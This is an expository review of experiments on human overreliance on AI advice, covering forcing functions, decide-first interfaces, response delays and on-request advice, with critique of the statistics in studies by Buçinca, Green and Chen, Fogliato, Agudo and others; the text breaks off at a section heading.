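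This arithmetic is approximate because it uses rounded, adjusted averages. The overall scores have standard errors of about 2 points each, so the true loss on right advice could be close to zero or twice as large. But the same calculation for the full decision shows the same pattern, with a fall from about 46 to 41 percent when the AI was right and a gain of 6 points when it was wrong, though here the loss slightly outweighs the gain.

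If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing would compare less well with simple explanations. On the ingredient choice, the gain from forcing when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right cancel out if the AI is right about 79 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the one in the experiment. With an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, accuracy would be about 69 percent with simple explanations and 65 percent with forcing. The break-even result therefore depends largely on the AI having been wrong on a quarter of the questions.

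The estimates also suggest that forcing helped people tell good advice from bad. With simple explanations, people accepted the AI's ingredient almost as often when it was wrong (about 64 percent of cases) as when it was right (about 72 percent). With forcing, the figures were 48 and 67 percent. Discernment, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. People also became less willing to accept advice in general, which offset most of the gain from better discernment.

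Even so, both groups did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. This shortfall must come from rejecting correct advice, because accepting the AI's errors can't put a person below the AI's own score. By the estimates above, people with simple explanations lost about 21 points by rejecting correct advice and regained 2 by correcting the AI's mistakes. People with forcing functions lost about 25 and regained 7. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to overreliance, but overreliance explains only why people didn't do better than the AI, which they could have done by accepting its correct advice and correcting more of its mistakes.

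### What people thought of the interfaces

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the interfaces that helped them most. Education researchers had similarly found that students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but actually learned more from active teaching that demanded more effort.

After each block, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, each measuring a different attitude, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

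| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Preference: "I would like to use this system frequently." | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Mental demand: "I found this task difficult." | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity: "The system was complex." | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between simple explanations and forcing. Trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but chance could explain both differences. People did not find the task harder with forcing, which is surprising for a step meant to make them think harder. They may have thought no harder than they would have with simple explanations, or they may have rated the difficulty of the meals rather than their own effort.

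The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in performance or in any of the ratings, so they cannot be reliably ranked and compared with people's opinions. The averages therefore do not support the trade-off reported in the paper's abstract, which says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

The claim rests largely on correlations between ratings and performance. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse. Those who found the task difficult tended to do better at picking the ingredient. People who trusted the AI more also more often chose the wrong ingredient it suggested. This matches the third prediction, which Buçinca and colleagues had stated as a correlation.

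A correlation of this kind can arise even if forcing has no effect on satisfaction. Trusting people tend to rate the AI highly and accept its errors whichever interface they use, while sceptical people tend to do neither. The correlation therefore doesn't show that an interface has to become less pleasant to become more effective. On questions where the AI was right, though, people who found the task difficult or the system complex tended to do worse, so a low opinion of the interface did not go with better decisions in general.

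Later accounts tend to overstate the finding. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* attributes to Buçinca the claim that participants disliked the interventions. But their average preference for the forcing designs was 3.62, above the middle of the scale and well above the rating for working without AI. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) attributes both the reduced overreliance and the dislike to the decide-first design in particular, but the results do not single out that design. According to *An Experimental Comparison*, participants often found the most effective steps "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The 2021 questionnaire asked about complexity but not about frustration.

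### Did forcing mainly help people who like to think?

The Need for Cognition questionnaire measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier research had found that high scorers benefit more from demanding software features. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing steps would likewise most help the people who already did best, widening the gap between them and everyone else. They therefore included four questions from the questionnaire and split participants at the median score.

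Across the interfaces with AI, high scorers got both choices right 44 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for low scorers. The table below shows how each half responded to forcing. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from simple explanations.

| | High scorers: simple explanations → forcing | Low scorers: simple explanations → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% → 29%* | 9% → 26%* |
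| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | 77% → 57%* | 50% → 37% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% → 11%* | 3% → 6% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56* | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Preference (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44* | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved significantly on all three measures in the table, while low scorers improved significantly only at finding the right ingredient. Forcing did not significantly reduce overreliance on the full decision or raise accuracy over all questions for either half of the participants.

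However, the researchers tested each half separately. A significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the halves differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman described this common mistake in *the difference* (2005). In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he gives the example of two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, and one with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. The results are only about one standard error apart, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

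When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions by 9 points among high scorers and 3 among low scorers. A rough calculation from the paper's test statistics gives a standard error of about 3 points for each gain and about 4 for the difference between them. The 6-point difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The halves differed even less in the other two measures of performance. Overreliance on the ingredient fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, about a quarter of its starting level in both halves. Forcing may well help high scorers more, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

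High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones, liked them less and found them more complex. Low scorers' ratings did not change significantly, and if anything they liked forcing slightly more. By the same rough method, the two halves' changes in preference differ by about 2 standard errors, which is borderline. One borderline result among several comparisons is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of the natural guess that people who dislike effort would resent a forcing step more.

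Later research has not settled the question. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the 2021 experiment as evidence that high scorers benefit more from forcing. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people judge loan applications with various AI explanations and found no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or mental workload. That experiment tested explanations without forcing steps, so it doesn't show whether the two groups would differ with forcing. Cau and Spano also report that an earlier maze-solving experiment, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), found no effect of Need for Cognition on overreliance, possibly because the mazes were so hard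 that nearly everyone relied on the AI.

### How far the results carry

The experiment can't show which of the three forcing designs works best. Participants made 663 decisions on wrong advice across the five interfaces with AI, or about 130 for each. With so few, the experiment could miss a fairly large difference between a 30-second wait and a decide-first step, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the designs are equally effective. Participants also used three other exploratory designs, whose results the paper leaves out.

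Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, in more than 55 percent of the questions, they chose to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. None of the 49 answered any question correctly, so they had probably not tried or not understood the task, and leaving them out is reasonable. But the results therefore describe people who made at least some effort. A forcing step in everyday software also has to work on users who click through without looking, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

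The experiment used a single task that most participants had no training for, and nothing important depended on their answers. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this but are somewhat confident that the results will generalise, because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. At least one later experiment gives reason for caution. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition.

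The AI's errors in the meal task were also unusually easy to catch. It made only one kind of mistake, and the evidence was visible in the photograph. A person who stopped to look at the plate had a good chance of noticing the rice that the AI had missed, and people without AI found the right ingredient about half the time. A radiologist whose software misjudges a faint shadow may look again and still see nothing wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how much a forcing step would help in such cases.

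Buçinca and colleagues also argue that some experiments can overstate how useful AI explanations are. These experiments use a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's answer from its explanation instead of making their own decision. People have to study the explanation to do this, so the task itself acts as a strong forcing function. The same explanation can do little for people who are making their own decisions and are free to ignore it.

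## Making people decide before they see the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, including a decide-first design in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. They had too few participants to show whether it works better or worse than the other two. Other researchers have since isolated the effect of having people answer first, and at least one pair had already done so in 2019.

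Having to enter a category before seeing the AI's gives a radiologist a reason to look at the mammogram. If the AI's category then differs from hers, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. She would often miss this signal in the ordinary interface, because she might never form an opinion that could conflict with the AI's. But the signal helps only if she goes back to the image to find out who is right, and then changes her answer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

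### Anchoring on the AI and anchoring on oneself

A radiologist who sees the AI's category first may anchor on it. Having her choose a category before she sees the AI's prevents this, but she can then anchor on her own answer.

People resist revising a decision for several reasons. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, mention the sunk cost effect (reluctance to abandon something after putting work into it), cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and confirmation bias (a preference for evidence that supports existing beliefs). They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though the reversals had improved their results. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

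Whether this stubbornness is good or bad depends on who is right more often when the person and the AI disagree. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms to decide which patients to call back for further tests, and her first answer is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right on 80 of the mammograms, they will disagree on 35, and the AI will be right on 20 of those. If the AI is right on only 60, they will disagree on 45, and she will be right on 30 of those.

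The table compares a flexible radiologist, who switches to the AI's answer in 60 percent of disagreements, with a stubborn one, who switches in 20 percent. Neither can tell when the AI is right in a disagreement.

| | Flexible | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, either AI | 70% | 40% |
| Right advice accepted, either AI | 90% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, AI right on 80 | 78 | 76 |
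| Correct decisions, AI right on 60 | 66 | 72 |

Being stubborn cuts her overreliance by 30 points with both AIs. She makes 6 more correct decisions with the weaker AI but 2 fewer with the stronger one. To do better with both, she would have to be selective about when she switches. If she switched to the AI's answer in 60 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 20 percent of those where it was wrong, she would make 84 correct decisions with the stronger AI and 78 with the weaker one. So it matters whether deciding first makes people more selective or just more stubborn.

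### Predicting missed court dates and unpaid loans

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared having people decide before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction, well before research on AI and forcing functions became common. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk read short profiles of 40 real people. In one task, 1,156 participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. In the other, 732 participants estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Green and Chen trained an algorithm on past cases to make the same predictions.

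Some participants made their estimates without the algorithm, some saw its estimate together with the profile, and some gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave another. Three further conditions tested other changes, such as explanations. Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect predictor would score 1, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.75.

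| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Decide-first, initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Decide-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, people who decided first ended up with significantly better estimates than people who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans). But the improvement was very small. Green and Chen calculate that making the algorithm about 1 percent better would have improved people's estimates by the same amount.

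Avoiding anchoring may also not explain the improvement. People in the decide-first condition made much better initial estimates than people working without the algorithm, even though neither group had seen the algorithm's estimate for that case. These initial estimates accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain over working without the algorithm. Green and Chen think people had learned to predict better by seeing the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases. People who saw the estimate immediately may have learned just as much, but this can't be checked because they never made a prediction without it.

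Deciding first did not make people more selective about when to follow the algorithm, which influenced their estimates about as much when its estimate was poor as when it was good. In both tasks, people in the decide-first condition tended to rate the algorithm as more accurate when it had done worse on their 40 cases. They could still benefit from the algorithm because it predicted better than they did on average.

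The decide-first condition also had a smaller racial disparity. When participants saw the algorithm's estimate immediately, their average departures from it differed by 2.3 percentage points between Black and white defendants, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Among participants who decided first, the gap was 0.6 points.

Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar experiment from 2021, also with lay participants, that found no anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders. This disagreement is not surprising, given how small Green and Chen's effects were.

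### Radiologists who committed to a diagnosis

Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60 percent or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output straight away, while eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The study treated a finding as actually present if at least half of the 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labelled the same images had seen it.

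Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent for those who decided first. This difference alone is weak evidence of anchoring (p = 0.07, one-sided). A better test compares findings just above and just below the confidence cut-off for flags. A finding the AI gives 58 percent confidence should look much like one it gives 62 percent, but only the second gets a red triangle.

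| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported, AI shown at once | Reported, decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing the cut-off for a flag raised the chance that radiologists reported a finding by 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's output first, and by 11 points when they made their own assessment first (p < 0.01 for the difference). The flag mostly affected the reporting of findings that needed no urgent care. Radiologists in both conditions reported about two-thirds of the flagged findings that were critical for the animal, perhaps because they looked harder at these regardless of the AI's output.

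The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's flags. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which amounts to about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the flags. By comparison, lay participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment switched in about 30 percent of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

To see whether this improved the radiologists' diagnoses, Fogliato and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. They used only findings on which they expected radiologists to agree.

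| | AI shown at once | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who decided first agreed slightly less with correct advice and resisted wrong advice slightly more. Given the standard errors, either difference could be due to chance. If the estimates are accurate, the gain on wrong advice is twice the loss on correct advice, so deciding first would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, and at that rate deciding first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

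The 2-point loss on correct advice is less worrying than it looks because it came from radiologists reporting things that were not there. When they decided first, they did this for 6 percent of the findings that the AI had correctly left unflagged, compared with 4 percent when they saw the AI's answer first. When the AI had correctly flagged a finding, radiologists missed it in 8 percent of cases if they decided first and 11 percent if they saw the AI's answer first. These differences are also small relative to the uncertainty, but they don't suggest that deciding first made radiologists overlook real problems that the AI had spotted.

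Across all findings, radiologists were 91 percent accurate when they saw the AI's answer at once and 90 percent accurate when they decided first. These figures are hard to interpret because only 7 percent of the findings were present, so answering "no" every time would have been 93 percent accurate. The share of real findings that radiologists missed is more informative, and it was nearly the same in both groups (16 and 17 percent).

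Fogliato and colleagues suspect that the radiologists who decided first didn't engage much with the AI's advice. They often spent little time on it. When they reported a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start. They called the AI useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

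The participants may have considered the advice properly and rejected it, since an experienced radiologist can quickly dismiss a flag on an image she has just examined. But if so, they should have been better at telling right flags from wrong ones, and the results don't clearly show that. An experiment with eight people in one condition can't settle the question. The participants also had only one image per animal and no medical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

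We can learn less about order from other studies with radiologists, because they use one order throughout or vary something else. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the experimenters told all readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, and false marks misled the inexperienced readers. Looking at the marks first seems the most likely order to cause anchoring, but the study had no comparison group that examined the scan first, so it can't show how much of the bias was due to the order.

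*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a study in which radiology residents rated mammograms alone, then rated them again at least four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier ratings in front of them. The researchers warn that the changes between the two rounds show how residents reassess an existing answer, not how they would read a mammogram with AI from scratch.

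*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI with a human as the first of two readers assessing each examination. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a human. So radiologists may anchor on a colleague's opinion at least as much as on an AI's. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

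### Judging guilt before or after seeing a wrong assessment

Lay participants in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) changed their answers a lot after committing to them, whereas the radiologists barely changed theirs. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend. Officials there see the system's assessment and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to research cited in the paper.

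In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven witness statements, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

For each case, every participant gave their own judgment (high, medium or low probability of guilt) with the AI's assessment off the screen. They also saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or modified it. Half of the participants gave their own judgment first, and the other half saw the AI's assessment first.

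| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct after confirming or modifying the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People's own judgments were much worse if they had already seen a wrong AI assessment, and much better if they had already seen a right one, than if they judged first (p < 0.001 for both). This is good evidence that the assessment influenced what people thought even after it had left the screen. But it doesn't show that a decide-first design works, because it compares people who had seen AI advice with people who had not yet seen any.

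The fairer test is how accurate people were when shown a wrong assessment. Those who had judged first were right 43.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The first group had been right 66.2 percent of the time before seeing the wrong assessment, so seeing it lowered their accuracy by 23 points, even though they had already recorded their own answers.

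Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong answer, compared with 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first. By subtraction, another 32 of the 74 settled on "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the correct one. A study that counted only accepted errors would have found little overreliance here and missed most of the damage to accuracy.

The interface may partly explain why these people gave up their answers when the radiologists kept theirs. The radiologists' diagnoses stayed in the form unless they changed them. Agudo and colleagues' participants got a new screen that asked them to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so keeping their own answer took extra clicks. It may also have mattered that the radiologists were experts doing familiar work. Neither experiment can separate these explanations, but a decide-first design that makes the AI's answer the default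 in the last step probably loses some of the benefit of asking for the person's answer first.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI assessment. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements and asked people for their own judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had already seen its assessment rated the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for those who had not. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8, respectively. Both differences were significant.

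Correct assessments moved people's judgments by only 2 to 4 points, and neither difference was significant. Agudo and colleagues take this to mean that correct advice helps less than wrong advice harms. That may be true of their task, but the witness statements were so clear that people hardly needed help, so correct advice could improve little. It could help much more in harder cases, such as a faint shadow on a mammogram.

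Deciding first again made no measurable difference once people saw the AI's wrong assessments. Of those who judged first, 31.3 percent got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw the AI's answer first (p = 0.765). Roughly a fifth to a quarter of each group accepted at least one of the errors.

Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a human instead make the decision, the AI give a second opinion to catch human errors, and an outside auditor or committee settle any disagreement. This would stop the first person from abandoning a good judgment, but it requires another person's time, and they did not test whether the auditor would choose better.

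### Starting a longer task with or without a chatbot

In all of these experiments, people made short judgments and the AI gave a definite answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied the order of independent work and AI use in a longer task. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

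Participants could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about the documents throughout the task, only in the first third, only in the last third, or not at all. They had either 10 minutes for the task, which pilot participants had found too short, or 30, which was plenty. Early and late access lasted for the same share of the task, so a difference between those two groups should be due to when they had access.

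Zhi and colleagues gave each essay a point for every valid argument, every reference to a document and every comment on how trustworthy a source was. They subtracted points for fabrications, writing errors and repeated arguments.

| Average essay score | Early access | Throughout | Late access | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

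The best time to give people the chatbot depended on how long they had to work (interaction p < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout did significantly better than people who got it late, but not significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, the four conditions did not differ significantly. The abstract says that having the chatbot from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but for the essays this was only a trend.

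The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for memory. After the task, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of 7, significantly lower than people without it, who scored 2.99. The chatbot users were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34.0 percent correct, against 44.3 percent).

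People who started alone also gained much more from the extra time. Going from 10 to 30 minutes raised the average essay score by 3.9 points with late access and 3.0 with no chatbot, but by only 1.2 with continuous access and 0.7 with early access. Zhi and colleagues checked which arguments in the essays had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who started alone made about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them under the longer time limit than under the shorter one, while people who started with the chatbot made almost no more, including those who then had 20 minutes without it. This looks like a broader form of anchoring, in which the chatbot's first replies limited what people considered afterward.

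Late access produced more balanced essays than no access, though not better ones. Zhi and colleagues measured balance as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. Among people given 30 minutes, the gap was significantly smaller with late access (3.42) than without the chatbot (4.41), although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had only argued against the offer added an average of about two arguments for it after the chatbot became available. They used the other side's arguments even though they had already written a draft, perhaps because they could do so without giving up their own conclusion.

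This experiment did not measure reliance. The chatbot had no planted errors, and in testing Zhi and colleagues found no case in which it misrepresented a document. Late access also isn't quite a decide-first design, because nobody had to record a decision before the chatbot appeared. The results suggest that people think of more for themselves when they start without the chatbot, but not that they would be better at catching its mistakes. Zhi and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings, in which students learned more from a chatbot's explanations of maths problems after trying the problems first, and writers had more original ideas when they got a chatbot only in the second half of the task.

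People who had 10 minutes and late access to the chatbot scored lowest in the experiment. Their descriptions of how they approached the task showed that 38 percent of them could not use the chatbot effectively. On average, they added fewer than one argument after it appeared. People who have to work alone first need enough time afterward to read the advice and use it.

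## Delaying the advice or giving it only on request

Delay and on-request designs don't require people to record an answer before seeing the advice, so they can't make people reluctant to change a recorded answer. Both designs give people time to think first, but don't show whether they did.

### What the wait is for

Suppose the radiologist opens a mammogram and the AI's category doesn't appear for 30 seconds. She has little else to do, so she studies the image and forms a rough opinion. When the category appears, she compares it with her opinion, and if the two differ, she looks at the image again. The design depends on her forming an opinion and then using it to check the advice, but the software can't detect whether she did either.

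She might instead watch the screen until the category appears. Or she might open the next patient's notes and come back after it has appeared, which puts her in the same position as a user of the ordinary interface, but 30 seconds later.

She might also treat the wait as information about the advice. She may accept the AI's category more readily if she thinks the AI is examining the image carefully, or less readily if she thinks it is struggling. Either reaction applies whether the category is right or wrong, so it changes only her response bias. To improve her discernment, she has to compare the advice with her own guess.

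### The slow-algorithm experiment

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found early evidence in favour of making people wait for an algorithm's advice. Designers had long considered fast responses a sign of good software. Some researchers had argued that slower technology gives people time to reflect, but it was unclear whether waiting helped anyone use an algorithm's advice. Park and colleagues varied the algorithm's speed in online and in-person studies where people made simple visual judgments with its help.

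When algorithms took longer to respond, people followed good ones more and bad ones somewhat less. If the delay had merely impressed people, they would have followed the bad algorithms more too, and if it had merely annoyed them, they would have followed the good ones less.

Interviews with the in-person participants support the intended explanation. Park's (2020) thesis on the same studies, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that people often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each arrived at an estimate, and to compare the two. Participants may have overstated how much they thought during the wait.

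Park and colleagues suggest that slower responses may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to consider someone for parole. But their participants could examine a picture while they waited, and a parole file offers much less to check by looking. Their result also concerns how well people tell a good algorithm from a bad one. A hospital's AI is usually right, so the radiologist has to recognise the few cases where it is wrong. People could get better at judging an algorithm as a whole without getting any better at spotting its individual errors.

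### Waiting for a chatbot

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested response delays in a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 240 US adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot began each reply 2, 9 or 20 seconds after receiving a message. The text then appeared at the same pace for everyone. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no label suggesting that the AI was thinking.

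Each participant did three short writing tasks with the chatbot's help. Half created something new, such as a slogan for a collaboration platform or ideas for keeping distracted students on task. The other half gave advice, for instance by improving a draft email to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

The length of the wait, from 2 to 20 seconds, did not significantly affect how many messages people sent or how often they copied and pasted. It also did not significantly affect the mental demand, effort or frustration they reported. The type of task mattered more to the number of messages, with people sending an average of 6.2 in the creative tasks and 5.1 in the advice tasks.

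People did rate the chatbot as more thoughtful after longer waits. On a seven-point scale, its average rating was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found it more useful with 9-second waits than with 2-second waits (6.44 against 6.19). The same model wrote the replies in all three groups, so the longer wait seems to have made its work look more careful. The differences were small, these ratings were all high, and trust did not change significantly.

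Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected their use of the chatbot and their opinion of its replies. About 45 percent reported little or no effect, and 31 percent took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 5 people, all with 9-second waits, described using the time productively, for example by rereading the instructions or planning their next message. Another 12 changed how they wrote their messages, and some of them put more into each message to avoid waiting again.

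Five out of 140 probably understates how many people thought during the wait, because the question didn't ask what they did with the time. The result is still very different from what Park and colleagues' interviews found, and the tasks may explain why. People estimating something in a picture can make their own estimate before the algorithm's arrives, but people waiting for ten slogans have no obvious guess to form and nothing to compare the reply with.

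In Tan and colleagues' experiment, waiting raised people's opinion of the AI without visibly changing how they used it. If the same happened with a radiologist's software, the delay could increase the overreliance it is meant to reduce. The experiment can't show whether waiting made people accept wrong advice less often, because the researchers planted no errors in the replies.

### Slowness as a sign of quality

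Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* describes nine studies in which 1,928 participants judged quick and slow predictions of, for example, sports results, sales and employee absences. Participants rated an algorithm's predictions as worse when it was slow, and were less willing to rely on them. They did not hold slowness against human forecasters in the same way.

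*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions one possible explanation, that people expect prediction to be easy for a computer, so extra effort doesn't suggest a better answer. They may expect thoughtful writing to take longer. If so, whether a 30-second wait makes an AI look careful or broken could depend on what users think the task involves.

Chen and colleagues also separated waiting for an answer from watching it appear. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When a model had answered the same question before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once.

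The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often in the second case. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. In 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Voters seem to have been impressed by seeing the answer being written rather than by the time it took.

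These votes compare two answers and don't measure reliance on wrong advice. They do suggest that a designer who adds a delay should also consider how the advice appears afterwards, since this alone can change how correct it seems. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange also made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question. Some follow-up questions are attempts to check an answer, so a delay could discourage this kind of checking while allowing time for another.

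A deliberate delay also raises an ethical problem. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can make people credit the AI with reasoning it never did, and recommend that designers explain such pauses or let users control them. During the 30-second delay that Buçinca and colleagues tested, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, though its advice was scripted. Designers could instead tell the radiologist honestly what the wait is for, with a message such as "Take a moment to look at the image first."

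### Why let people ask

One reason to show advice only on request is that people can resist advice they did not want. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, studied consumers who had already formed a preference, like a car buyer who has read about several models before an expert recommends one. When unsolicited advice contradicted their preference, people reacted against it rather than just ignoring it. When an expert recommended a clearly attractive option, people found the decision easier and were more satisfied.

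When the advice is right, this resistance is a form of underreliance, so an on-request design that prevents it should help people accept right advice. But this doesn't suggest that they would reject wrong advice more often. They might even accept more of it, since a person who resists all contradictory advice also resists the AI's errors. Delay and decide-first designs may provoke the same resistance, because they encourage people to form an opinion and then show them advice they didn't ask for.

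Having the AI offer help before giving it may not be enough to avoid resistance. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read short scenarios about AI help. Unsolicited help threatened their sense of themselves more than help they had requested, and it made no significant difference whether the AI acted at once or first offered and waited for a yes. People reading a scenario may react differently from people at work. But if the result holds, a pop-up saying that the AI has a suggestion could irritate the radiologist about as much as the suggestion itself, whereas a button that does nothing until clicked might not.

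On-request advice also spares people the work of judging advice they don't need. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that deciding whether to rely on a recommendation takes effort every time one appears. When an AI sometimes withheld its advice, people who considered themselves experts became more receptive to the advice they got. The software controlled when advice appeared, so the result doesn't show what happens when users control it. Being more receptive also doesn't necessarily make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

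### When asking selectively helps

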